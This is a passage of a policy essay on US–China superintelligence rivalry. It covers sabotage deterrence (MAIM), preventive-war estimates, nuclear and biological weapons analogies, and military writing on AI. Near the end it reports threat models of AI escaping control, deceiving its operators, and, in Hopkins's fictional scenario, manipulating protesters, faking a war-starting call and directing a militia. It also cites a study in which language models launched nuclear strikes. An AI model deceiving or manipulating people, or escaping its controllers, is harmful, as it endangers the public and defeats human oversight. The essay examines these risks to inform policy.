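An attack on American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could go further and try to deter MAIM attacks by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. China's leaders might then accept the possibility of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

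Physical attacks pose another problem. Mazarr says that neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz adds that states have seldom struck to stop a rival's weapons programme, even when it would have made strategic sense and the danger was less speculative. He thinks deterrence requires each side to believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would act. Without that belief, even a genuine threat might fail to deter.

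Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments may come to see an attempt to monopolise superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. A state that escalated gradually from mild measures could also show that it was serious without starting a war. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which states already carry out on each other, but much less so for missiles.

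Delaney tried to estimate the chance that Chinese attacks would make the United States back down from a race it was leading. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

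These are one researcher's guesses, and most of that 25% is not deterrence in the strict sense, because in the sequence Delaney describes, China attacks before the United States backs down. By the same figures, there is about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could start a much larger war. The threat would work as its advocates intend only if an American government foresaw all this and decided not to race, or at least not visibly, which Delaney says might happen.

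Burdette and Demelash (2025) are more sceptical that states would fight over AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they compared three scenarios for a preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

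This is a problem for MAIM, which depends mostly on the laggard's threat to the frontrunner. If a state that already has AGI is the more likely attacker, the laggard has a reason to hurry or hide its work before the frontrunner reaches AGI. The low overall risk is good for peace, but it also suggests that a frontrunner may not be very afraid of the laggard's threats.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from the same research that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It saw a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because a warning about superintelligence might make leaders more careful with their own projects but might also make them readier to attack someone else's.

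### A reward for holding back

A threat deters a state only if that state would be better off giving in. So China would have to convince the United States that if the United States slowed down, China would neither attack it nor race past it. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. If China attacked while continuing to build AI itself, he would expect the United States to escalate.

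The frontrunner also has to make promises, and they may be harder to believe. Nobody could enforce a promise by Washington not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, just as nobody could enforce a promise to share the benefits. As a possible remedy, Delaney mentions that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. He doubts that it would want to accept such a strict limit. China would also have to trust that the training had worked.

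Verification would help each side trust the other's promises about its present behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could give states a strong reason to accept inspections, which they are otherwise unlikely to do, and provide a way to enforce a pause. In the RAND game, a country would hold back only if it was confident enough that its rival would too. A believable threat to disable any project that broke the agreement could provide some of that confidence.

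But MAIM also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. Delaney observes that its supporters should not want American AI companies to reach the highest level of security, since a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it quietly is less likely to use missiles. Weaker security would also let the rival steal the models. Staying vulnerable conflicts with Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which would make the AI industry harder to damage.

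Mazarr would replace the threats with a promise by each country not to attack the other's AI, supported by better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. His plan would rely mainly on resilience. He fears that MAIM would have both sides watching each other with near paranoia, in what he, Rehman and Mueller called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His plan seems safer if superintelligence arrives unevenly and in many small steps, as he expects. If one side suddenly pulled far ahead, the promise not to attack would matter most but also be hardest to keep. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

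### The "suicide region"

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the hope of deterrence a "comforting delusion". It describes the United States and China as trapped in a "suicide region", the term Tan uses, where both governments know that AGI could bring ruin but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The essay argues that a rational state accepts the danger and races, because everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize.

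As in Tan's model, this follows if a state is certain that its rival will go ahead. The essay assumes the point that most needs proof when it calls defeat "guaranteed" for the side that waits.

Tan's example shows how much depends on that certainty. Deploying AGI costs 1, the chance of keeping control is 50%, and a disaster costs D. Now let q be the probability that the rival will deploy its system if this state waits, and suppose that both sides get 0 if neither does. Deploying is then better than waiting only if AGI is worth more than

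2 + (1 − q) × D.

When q is 100%, the second term disappears, leaving Tan's original threshold of 2. If q is 90% and D is 1,000, the threshold rises to 102. A state that values AGI at 100 should deploy if it is certain that its rival will, but wait if it sees at least a 10% chance that the rival would hold back.

Sabotage has a weaker effect in this example. Suppose the rival is certain to try, but each side can stop the other's system nine times out of ten. The threshold rises only from 2 to 20, because sabotage makes disaster less likely by the same amount whichever side goes first. The state that values AGI at 100 would still try. A further punishment worth 5 for a failed attempt would deter it. If sabotage worked only half the time, the punishment would have to be worth about 48.

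According to the essay, states cannot rely on trust and must restructure the game instead. Inspections are one way they could do this, by giving each government a reason to put q below 100%.

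## What earlier weapons programmes show

Models can be used to work out what a government should do if it fears its own weapon, but not what governments actually do. The closest evidence of their behaviour comes from nuclear and biological weapons, several of which frightened the people who built them. The table lists the main cases.

| Case | Danger feared | Would it fall on the developer? | Belief about the rival | Decision |
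|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942 | One explosion burns the whole atmosphere | Yes | Germany may be building a bomb | Calculate, then continue |
| Manhattan Project, from late 1944 | An arms race with the Soviet Union | Yes, later | Germany has no bomb | Continue |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Mass killing, an arms race, global fallout | Partly | The Soviet Union can build one too | Go ahead |
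| "Missile gap", 1957–61 | A Soviet attack | Not from its own missiles | The Soviet Union is ahead (false) | Build faster |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout, the spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | It will stop tests that others can detect | Ban all but underground tests |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Uncontrollable epidemics | Possibly | It probably has a programme | Renounce them |
| Missile defence, 1972 | An endless race between shields and warheads | Indirectly | It will add warheads to beat a shield | Limit shields |
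| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Leaks and epidemics | Yes | The United States is cheating (false) | Expand in secret |

### A fear that calculation removed

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller were leading a study of whether a fission bomb could set off a larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller noticed that either explosion would create heat never before seen on Earth, which might start a nuclear reaction in the surrounding air or water that would spread around the world. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a single test could have caused this disaster, whether it was an American test or a secret German one.

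Of the fears raised by earlier weapons programmes, the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere most resembles the fear of losing control of a superintelligence. The disaster could have happened without a war, and it would have killed the developers along with everyone else. Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than run such a risk.

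Compton never had to make that choice. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that a runaway explosion was impossible, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. Three of the project's scientists explained why in a 1946 report. A nuclear fire can spread only if each burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. The most dangerous reaction in air would be between nitrogen nuclei, so the scientists compared the energy it would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked data, they chose figures that exaggerated the danger, but they still found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Because the argument was complicated and the experiments few, they also recommended further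 work. A later study found that even a bomb of 20 million megatons could not ignite the oceans unless they contained about twenty times as much deuterium as they do.

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. If Buck reported him correctly, the median AI researcher's 5% estimate is about 17,000 times his limit. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, insisted that the disaster was impossible.

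Ord praises the scientists for checking but worries about how they did it. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and people who badly wanted the bomb were judging whether it was safe. Experts of the same calibre later made a serious mistake in a calculation they had worked on for longer. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory expected a 5-megaton explosion. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted.

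The 1942 case shows that scientists in a wartime race were willing to report a possible danger and investigate it. It doesn't show whether their government would have stopped if they had confirmed the danger or been unable to settle the question. AI developers can't settle whether a system will escape control, because there is no agreed way to calculate the chance of it.

### Racing after the reason has gone

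Many scientists joined the atomic project because they feared a German bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum began the British programme, argued that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply was the threat of a similar one. Ord considers this reasonable even in hindsight, since Germany had started early and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Signs of the American project did speed up the German one slightly.

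In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the American project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of the year because the reason for his work no longer existed, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

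By then officials had other reasons to continue the project. The war with Japan was still going on, and the government had spent about $1.8 billion in three years, more than a hundred times as much as in the three years before. At its peak the project employed one in every thousand Americans. Officials would have found it hard to explain stopping so close to the end.

Some of the scientists had meanwhile begun to fear an arms race with the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr proposed preventing one by making the Soviets partners in the project. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord observes that the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had the main secrets. The scientists' work, passed on by those spies, sped up the Soviet programme. Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had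 known the Germans would fail.

The "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, followed a similar course. Satellite photographs had disproved it by September 1961, but John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap the year before, kept building missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land. The Soviet Union responded by building more of its own and had passed that number by 1970.

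A programme started out of fear of a rival can therefore continue after the fear proves mistaken, so better intelligence about rivals may not be enough to calm an AI race. An American president who learned that China was not racing would have one less reason to hurry, but by then companies, agencies and investors would have their own reasons to continue.

### The hydrogen bomb

The US decision to build the hydrogen bomb is a well-documented test of whether fear of a weapon can stop its development, because officials on both sides of the debate wrote down their arguments. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super".

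The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, although its members thought there was a better than even chance of building one within five years. A fission bomb would ignite deuterium, and since more deuterium could always be added cheaply, the size of the explosion had no natural limit. Six members wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that the United States should never build the weapon. They doubted that building it would deter the Soviet Union from doing the same. If the Soviets ever used one, they thought, the United States could make a comparable reply with its large stock of atomic bombs.

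Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to make the same promise. They argued that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test from a distance, even without inspectors. The president therefore had advice that the weapon added little, that existing bombs could deter its use, and that cheating would probably be detected.

Governments also had some reason to fear that the bomb would harm its owner. At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) tried to estimate in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many atomic bombs would cause pollution of that kind. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, warned that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might pollute the atmosphere dangerously. But this was one of eleven technical points, and the commission was still waiting for even a tentative answer. And because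 the danger came from exploding the bombs, a government could build them as a deterrent and hope never to face it.

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split over the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two others advised Truman not to build it at that time. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace. Henry Smyth, another of the three, pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He thought it might also shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe and would have no good effect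 on the Kremlin.

According to the memorandum, the Soviets could probably build a hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the Americans. The political climate helped Dean's side. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York recalls the 1948 communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the founding of the People's Republic of China the following year. Advocates of the bomb said that the Soviets would eventually build one, and that if the United States went without, it could amount to surrender.

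On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. According to an official at the final meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that there was no choice. A directive of the same day, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, ordered a review of American strategy in light of a "possible thermonuclear bomb capability of the Soviet Union".

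In the models, a government reasons this way if it is sure that its rival will go ahead. But Truman reportedly asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, not whether they would build it if the United States held back. Nobody put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Moscow to find out. The answer would probably have been discouraging. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

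Even so, the United States might have been able to wait safely. York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged with hindsight that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test one of comparable design until 1955. If the United States had waited for evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, it might have fallen a little behind for a while, but it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs to protect it. A frontrunner in AI could not rely on the same protection if the first superintelligence brought a decisive advantage.

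### One weapon, two decisions

The American renunciation of biological weapons is the clearest case of a great power giving up a whole class of weapons on its own. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them and ordered the stockpile destroyed, keeping only defensive research. He acted without a treaty and could not know whether the Soviet Union would follow.

Nixon justified renouncing biological weapons on the grounds that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. An epidemic could spread back to the country that started it, so self-deterrence probably played some part in the decision.

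But the weapons were also not very useful. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Some advisers added that biological weapons were cheap, so the main result of an American programme might be that poorer countries learned how to threaten the United States. In the RAND model's terms, the gap between winning and losing this race was small, so a modest danger was enough to outweigh it. The US government also feared the effects of nuclear weapons, but it kept thousands of them because it thought it needed them.

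In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Plague and smallpox pass from person to person, so an attack using them could have spread to Soviet citizens.

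In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, said he had believed that the United States had a secret programme too, until he toured the old American sites in December 1991.

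The Sverdlovsk leak suggests that an AI accident might not make governments careful. The Soviet government could hide the leak, believed the United States was doing the same work, and saw no reason to stop. A free press and a suspicious public would have made the leak harder to hide.

AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* finds that strong social norms can sometimes hold back even valuable technologies, but that governments and companies will break them if they think they can do so in secret. Biological weapons fit both parts of this finding. The norm against them was strong enough to make the Soviet Union sign the treaty banning them, but it continued its programme in secret.

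### Agreements that each side could check

Fear played a larger part in the 1963 test ban. Open-air nuclear tests spread fallout over everyone, including the testing country's own citizens. Fallout from Castle Bravo sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within a few years researchers were finding radioactive strontium in American children's teeth, and the public was pressing for an end to testing.

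The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed nearly three years later, in September 1961, and the United States followed within two weeks. The pause collapsed as soon as one side broke it, much like cooperation under the grim trigger in RAND's repeated game.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted much longer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests. Both countries moved their testing below ground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before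 it.

People wanted a ban on nuclear tests because they feared fallout, but the scope of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty depended largely on what could be verified. The treaty ended most of the harm that the testing states were doing to their own citizens, but the arms race continued. An AI agreement could turn out the same way if governments banned the most alarming public uses and kept developing more capable systems in secret.

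Fear of the weapon had much less to do with the 1972 treaty on missile defence, because a missile shield does not directly endanger its owner. But if one country built a shield, its rival could add warheads to overwhelm it, leaving both poorer and no safer. When American officials made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he was indignant at the idea that defending one's country could be wrong. Five years later the two countries agreed to build no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

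The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By then both had reason to doubt that such defences would stop a large attack. Each could see the other's radars and launchers by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller countries.

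The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the weapons, argue Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). They contrast the treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China might likewise reject the deal that Aschenbrenner suggests offering once the United States is sure to win, since it may see the offer as a demand to accept defeat.

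### Nuclear winter

The fear of nuclear winter is probably the closest parallel to the fear of losing control of a superintelligence. In 1983, American scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool much of the world for months. Harvests would then fail even in countries that had not been bombed, including the country that attacked first.

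This should deter an attacker even if its victim cannot strike back. In Tan's nuclear example from the last section, the attacker loses 1 by mounting a first strike. If the strike is certain to disarm the victim, the attacker gains whenever the prize is worth more than 1. If smoke from the attack also does 500 of damage to the attacker's own country, the prize must be worth more than 501.

The idea of nuclear winter reached the leaders of both the United States and the Soviet Union. In a 1985 newspaper interview, President Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter to the year without a summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. The former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Russian and American studies of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen by more than four-fifths.

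It is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to the theory of nuclear winter. Gorbachev also faced a weak economy and wanted better relations with the West. The Chernobyl disaster shook his government in 1986, and the Soviet Union collapsed five years later. The best evidence that the theory mattered is Gorbachev's recollection long afterwards.

The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but very uncertain. It concluded that the theory strengthened the case for the existing policy of deterring war, developing missile defences and negotiating arms reductions. Carl Sagan had argued that arsenals should shrink until they could no longer cause a nuclear winter, but no nuclear power adopted that goal.

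Disagreement among scientists also weakened the warning about nuclear winter. In 1986 two climate researchers found milder cooling, which they described as more like a nuclear autumn, but studies since 2007 have again found severe effects. A government that didn't want to change its plans could wait for better estimates, and governments can do the same with the risk of losing control of AI.

The parallel is weak in one respect. Nuclear winter would come from using the weapons, so a country could accept everything Sagan said and still keep them, reasoning that a more terrible war is less likely to happen. If Ash is right that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, a government that believed in the danger would have to refrain from building one. Fear would then have a larger role than it had in the 1980s, but governments would also have to give up much more.

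*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, also argues that the AI threat is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. It warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the nuclear arms race.

### Why warnings about the bomb changed so little

After Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians said that the bomb threatened civilisation, and they called for international control or even world government. Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, asks why countries built nuclear weapons anyway and still have them. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that requires extraordinary measures.

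Part of the answer is that people disagreed about the threat when it would have been easiest to act. Truman was only half persuaded of it, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had built armies, alliances and defence plans around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about it and hard to change by the time they understand it.

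Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse. In his summary of the article, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall argues that this can seem worthwhile to people alive today, who enjoy most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations. For example, if the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term, 50% over 70 years and 95% over 300 years. Each government could reasonably expect to get through its own term without a nuclear war and leave the problem to the next.

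Rendall doesn't think most people calculate so coldly. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it as one of their country's biggest problems. It seems distant compared with unemployment or inflation, and they feel unable to do anything about it. Politicians with only a few years in office appear to take the same view.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* traces the failure to the system of sovereign states. States plan as if they will last indefinitely, but the warnings of the 1940s implied that humanity might not survive. Taking those warnings seriously would have required governments to question their own sovereignty, so they were inclined to treat the bomb as something the world could live with. The Baruch Plan fits this explanation because it asked each country to hand its most powerful weapon to someone else.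 Rendall's explanation adds more about why later governments did not try again.

The disagreement about the threat clearly carries over to AI, where experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Rendall is less sure that the slow build-up of risk does, but he argues that it could, because a solution to the control problem might be partial or might not last. Some risk would then remain every year, whereas people often think of superintelligence as a danger to get through once, after which a well-designed system would be safe. Rendall and colleagues expect early success to breed complacency, as decades without nuclear war have done.

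If Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the next year is roughly right, the danger is so near that leaders could not expect to leave it to their successors. That should make it easier to act on than the nuclear danger. But they would also have very little time, and Truman's government could not agree on the threat even after the atomic bomb had destroyed two cities.

Rendall quotes an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, in which competing companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Every safe step makes the next one look safer than it is. An observer in 1960 could have said that each year without a nuclear war made the next year look safer than it was.

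### How far the comparison goes

Where restraint held, states gave up something they could manage without. Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, the testing states could test underground, and neither superpower trusted its missile shield. The two nuclear treaties also limited things a rival could see from outside. Fear was strongest in the case of the test ban, where it created public pressure. But no government in these cases gave up a weapon it believed would decide its survival.

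By that standard, superintelligence is a hard case. People who favour racing believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and AI work is difficult to observe. But the shared danger is greater than in any of the successful cases, and it could arise before anyone used the system as a weapon. Only the ignition scare combined these features, and physicists dispelled it with a calculation.

There are too few cases to say how much weight each condition deserves. They also involve the same two superpowers, and one decision often led to another. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had frightened both governments for reasons that had little to do with fallout. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses the arms race of those years to argue for moving rapidly to arms control for AI. The history suggests that a severe scare can help bring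 about arms control. But the Soviet Union agreed to the test ban after finishing a large series of tests, including the most powerful nuclear explosion ever, so neither fear nor the crisis fully explains the agreement.

Hindsight also distorts these cases. Fear of a missile gap looks foolish now that the Soviet missile numbers are known, and scientists' calm in 1942 looks admirable because a nuclear explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere. The historical record makes past gambles look safer than they were, since nobody would have survived to record one that destroyed humanity.

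AI also differs from the weapons themselves. A stored hydrogen bomb does nothing until someone launches it, and it cannot copy itself or persuade its guards to release it. Governments learned to control their arsenals with locks, codes and rules for the people in charge, but these methods would be much less reliable against a system that could look for ways around them. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because germs can multiply and spread without orders, though they cannot plan. Nixon's fear of "uncontrollable consequences" from such weapons would also apply to a runaway AI.

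Hatz lists other differences that critics of the nuclear comparison have raised. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz argues that history is still useful because it can teach us why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. One such lesson is that restraint may require giving up more with AI. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the hydrogen bomb had no apparent peacetime use, so forgoing it would have cost the American economy nothing, but the United States still built it. A government that stopped short of superintelligence might have to forgo new medicines and faster growth as well as a weapon.

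## What military colleges and defence writers say about the dangers

The US government feared the hydrogen bomb and built it anyway, largely because it expected the Soviet Union to build one. Some military officers and teachers now reason similarly about superintelligence. Their work appears in magazines that officers read and in the journals and theses of war colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts.

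This section tests the hypothesis that military authors acknowledge the danger of losing control but still conclude that their own side must not fall behind. If armed forces generally reason this way, fear of losing control will do little to slow a race. Of the ten main texts and talks, one fits the hypothesis well, another fits it mildly and four fit it in part. The authors disagree more than the hypothesis suggests.

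### A weapon that might not obey

Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army War College's class of 2017, wrote an essay for the college's online journal, War Room, asking strategists to treat AI as a permanent threat. He starts from five premises: superintelligence is realistic, nobody will limit its development, companies will build it before armies do, the companies' interests differ from the state's, and it could destroy humanity. To show that it could do so without malice, Sullivan borrows Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking robot that covers the world in strawberry fields, leaving no room for anything else.

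Sullivan calls the hope of controlling a superintelligence a logical fallacy, because somebody would have to give it goals that stayed safe under all future conditions and predict how it would interpret them. He thinks this would take godlike foresight. The difficulty is serious, but he doesn't prove that it can't be solved. He defines runaway self-improvement as an event that nobody intends, and so assumes part of what he needs to show. He is also inconsistent about the odds, since he says the most dangerous outcome is the most likely one but later calls extinction "a possibility, if not yet a probability". He argues better about the consequences of being wrong, since strategists already plan for epidemics and nuclear war without knowing how likely they are.

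The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) wrote about the same danger in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, for Marine Corps University Press. He describes three relationships between people and armed machines. A person "in the loop" approves each important action. A person "on the loop" watches and can step in. A person who has fallen off the loop can no longer keep up. He expected armies to drift towards the last of these and end up with weapons that could decide against their owners' wishes.

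The companion article, *The Singleton Paradox*, takes its title from "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single authority that runs the world. A state might give a superintelligence that role for protection, but its people could never be sure whether the system was protecting, deceiving or imprisoning them.

In 2023 Zweibelson thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he expects it within ten years and calls 2027 to 2030 the crucial period. He uses "AGI" to mean a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. He writes that operators can control nuclear weapons, but that this system could turn on its operators, perhaps without their noticing.

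Zweibelson sorts opinion about AI into three "tribes":

- Boomers expect progress to level off and AI to remain a tool that people control.
- Doomers expect an apocalypse, because either an authoritarian state will win the race or the AI will enslave or destroy humanity.
- Groomers think nobody can stop AI, but that careful management could bring endless resources and happiness.

The doomers don't really belong in one group, because those who fear a Chinese victory want to develop AI faster and those who fear the AI itself want to stop. Zweibelson has both fears, which explains much of the tension in his advice.

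Salmon, Baber and colleagues, who study the safety of complex systems, took a more methodical approach. They imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI, mapped its functions and the flow of information around it, and asked what would happen if each part or link failed. They found five kinds of risk. Existing defence design processes could deal with most of the risks of poor performance, but conventional safety management has never had to deal with an aircraft that pursues the wrong goals or is more intelligent than the people in charge of it. The other two risks were enfeeblement, in which people come to depend too much on the machine, and over-control.

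The study recommends controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider organisation around it. The aircraft it analyses doesn't exist, so it can't show how likely any of these failures are. Still, it gives an air force a reason for caution that doesn't depend on believing that AGI could cause human extinction, since air forces don't normally fly aircraft they can't show to be safe.

Doubts about control have also appeared in China's military press. Rong and Hu (2025) published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Both work at China's National Defence University, which trains the country's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, led the design of the first large computer system the PLA built for wargames. The article uses the English abbreviation "AGI", which suggests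 that Rong and Hu mean AI at or above human level, since the usual Chinese term can also mean general-purpose software.

Rong and Hu ask whether people could still supervise an AGI that had surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and they leave the question open. They also see a dilemma for deterrence. If commanders don't let AGI fire weapons by itself, it will frighten an enemy much less. If they do, they let a machine decide who lives and who dies. Rong and Hu also mention a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position.

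### An enemy who keeps control

Kyle Hopkins, a US Army major, was more worried about a superintelligence that served its owner. In *Singularity Race* (2022), his master's thesis for the US Army Command and General Staff College, he asks how an adversary might use one against the United States. He lists 13 things it could do, such as impersonating people in real time and taking over computer networks, and writes a fictional scenario to show how these abilities might work together.

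In the scenario, the head of a technology company owns the superintelligence, which begins by removing its competition. In 2036 it manipulates protesters into burning down a rival laboratory. The laboratory's backups vanish, and police arrest its lead researcher because of faked photographs. One night in 2040, a Chinese general and an American admiral each answer a call on a secure line. Each hears a voice he trusts falsely report that the other side is attacking, and a war begins. Later that year the superintelligence directs an American militia whose members think they are following a senator. While the great powers fight, its owner presents the superintelligence to the United Nations, where it offers to govern better than people can.

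Hopkins used a method from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to rate the resulting risks. He rated the risk to the security of the American homeland as extreme, and the risks to the command of forces abroad and to American interests overseas as major. The ratings depend on a story he made up, so they are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. But the story shows that a country with a reliable way to control its own superintelligence could still be harmed by somebody else's. It also shows a weakness in the idea of deterring a race by threatening sabotage. If an AI could fake an attack convincingly, two states that were ready to strike early might go to war over an attack that never happened.

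Zweibelson describes something similar, which he calls phantasmal war. It targets a society's shared sense of what is real. In one of his stories, China moves against Taiwan and about 80% of Taiwanese people lose the will to resist almost overnight. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the other 20% seldom use computers or certain social media.

These writers also expect fear of an enemy's system to cause attacks. Rong and Hu think AGI would favour the attacker, making a first strike the best defence and creating new security dilemmas. Hopkins expects rivals to use harsher methods as one state gets further ahead. Zweibelson suggests that some societies may see AGI as the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike, most likely just before a rival could use its system. Burdette and Demelash studied preventive attack more systematically and judged it unlikely.

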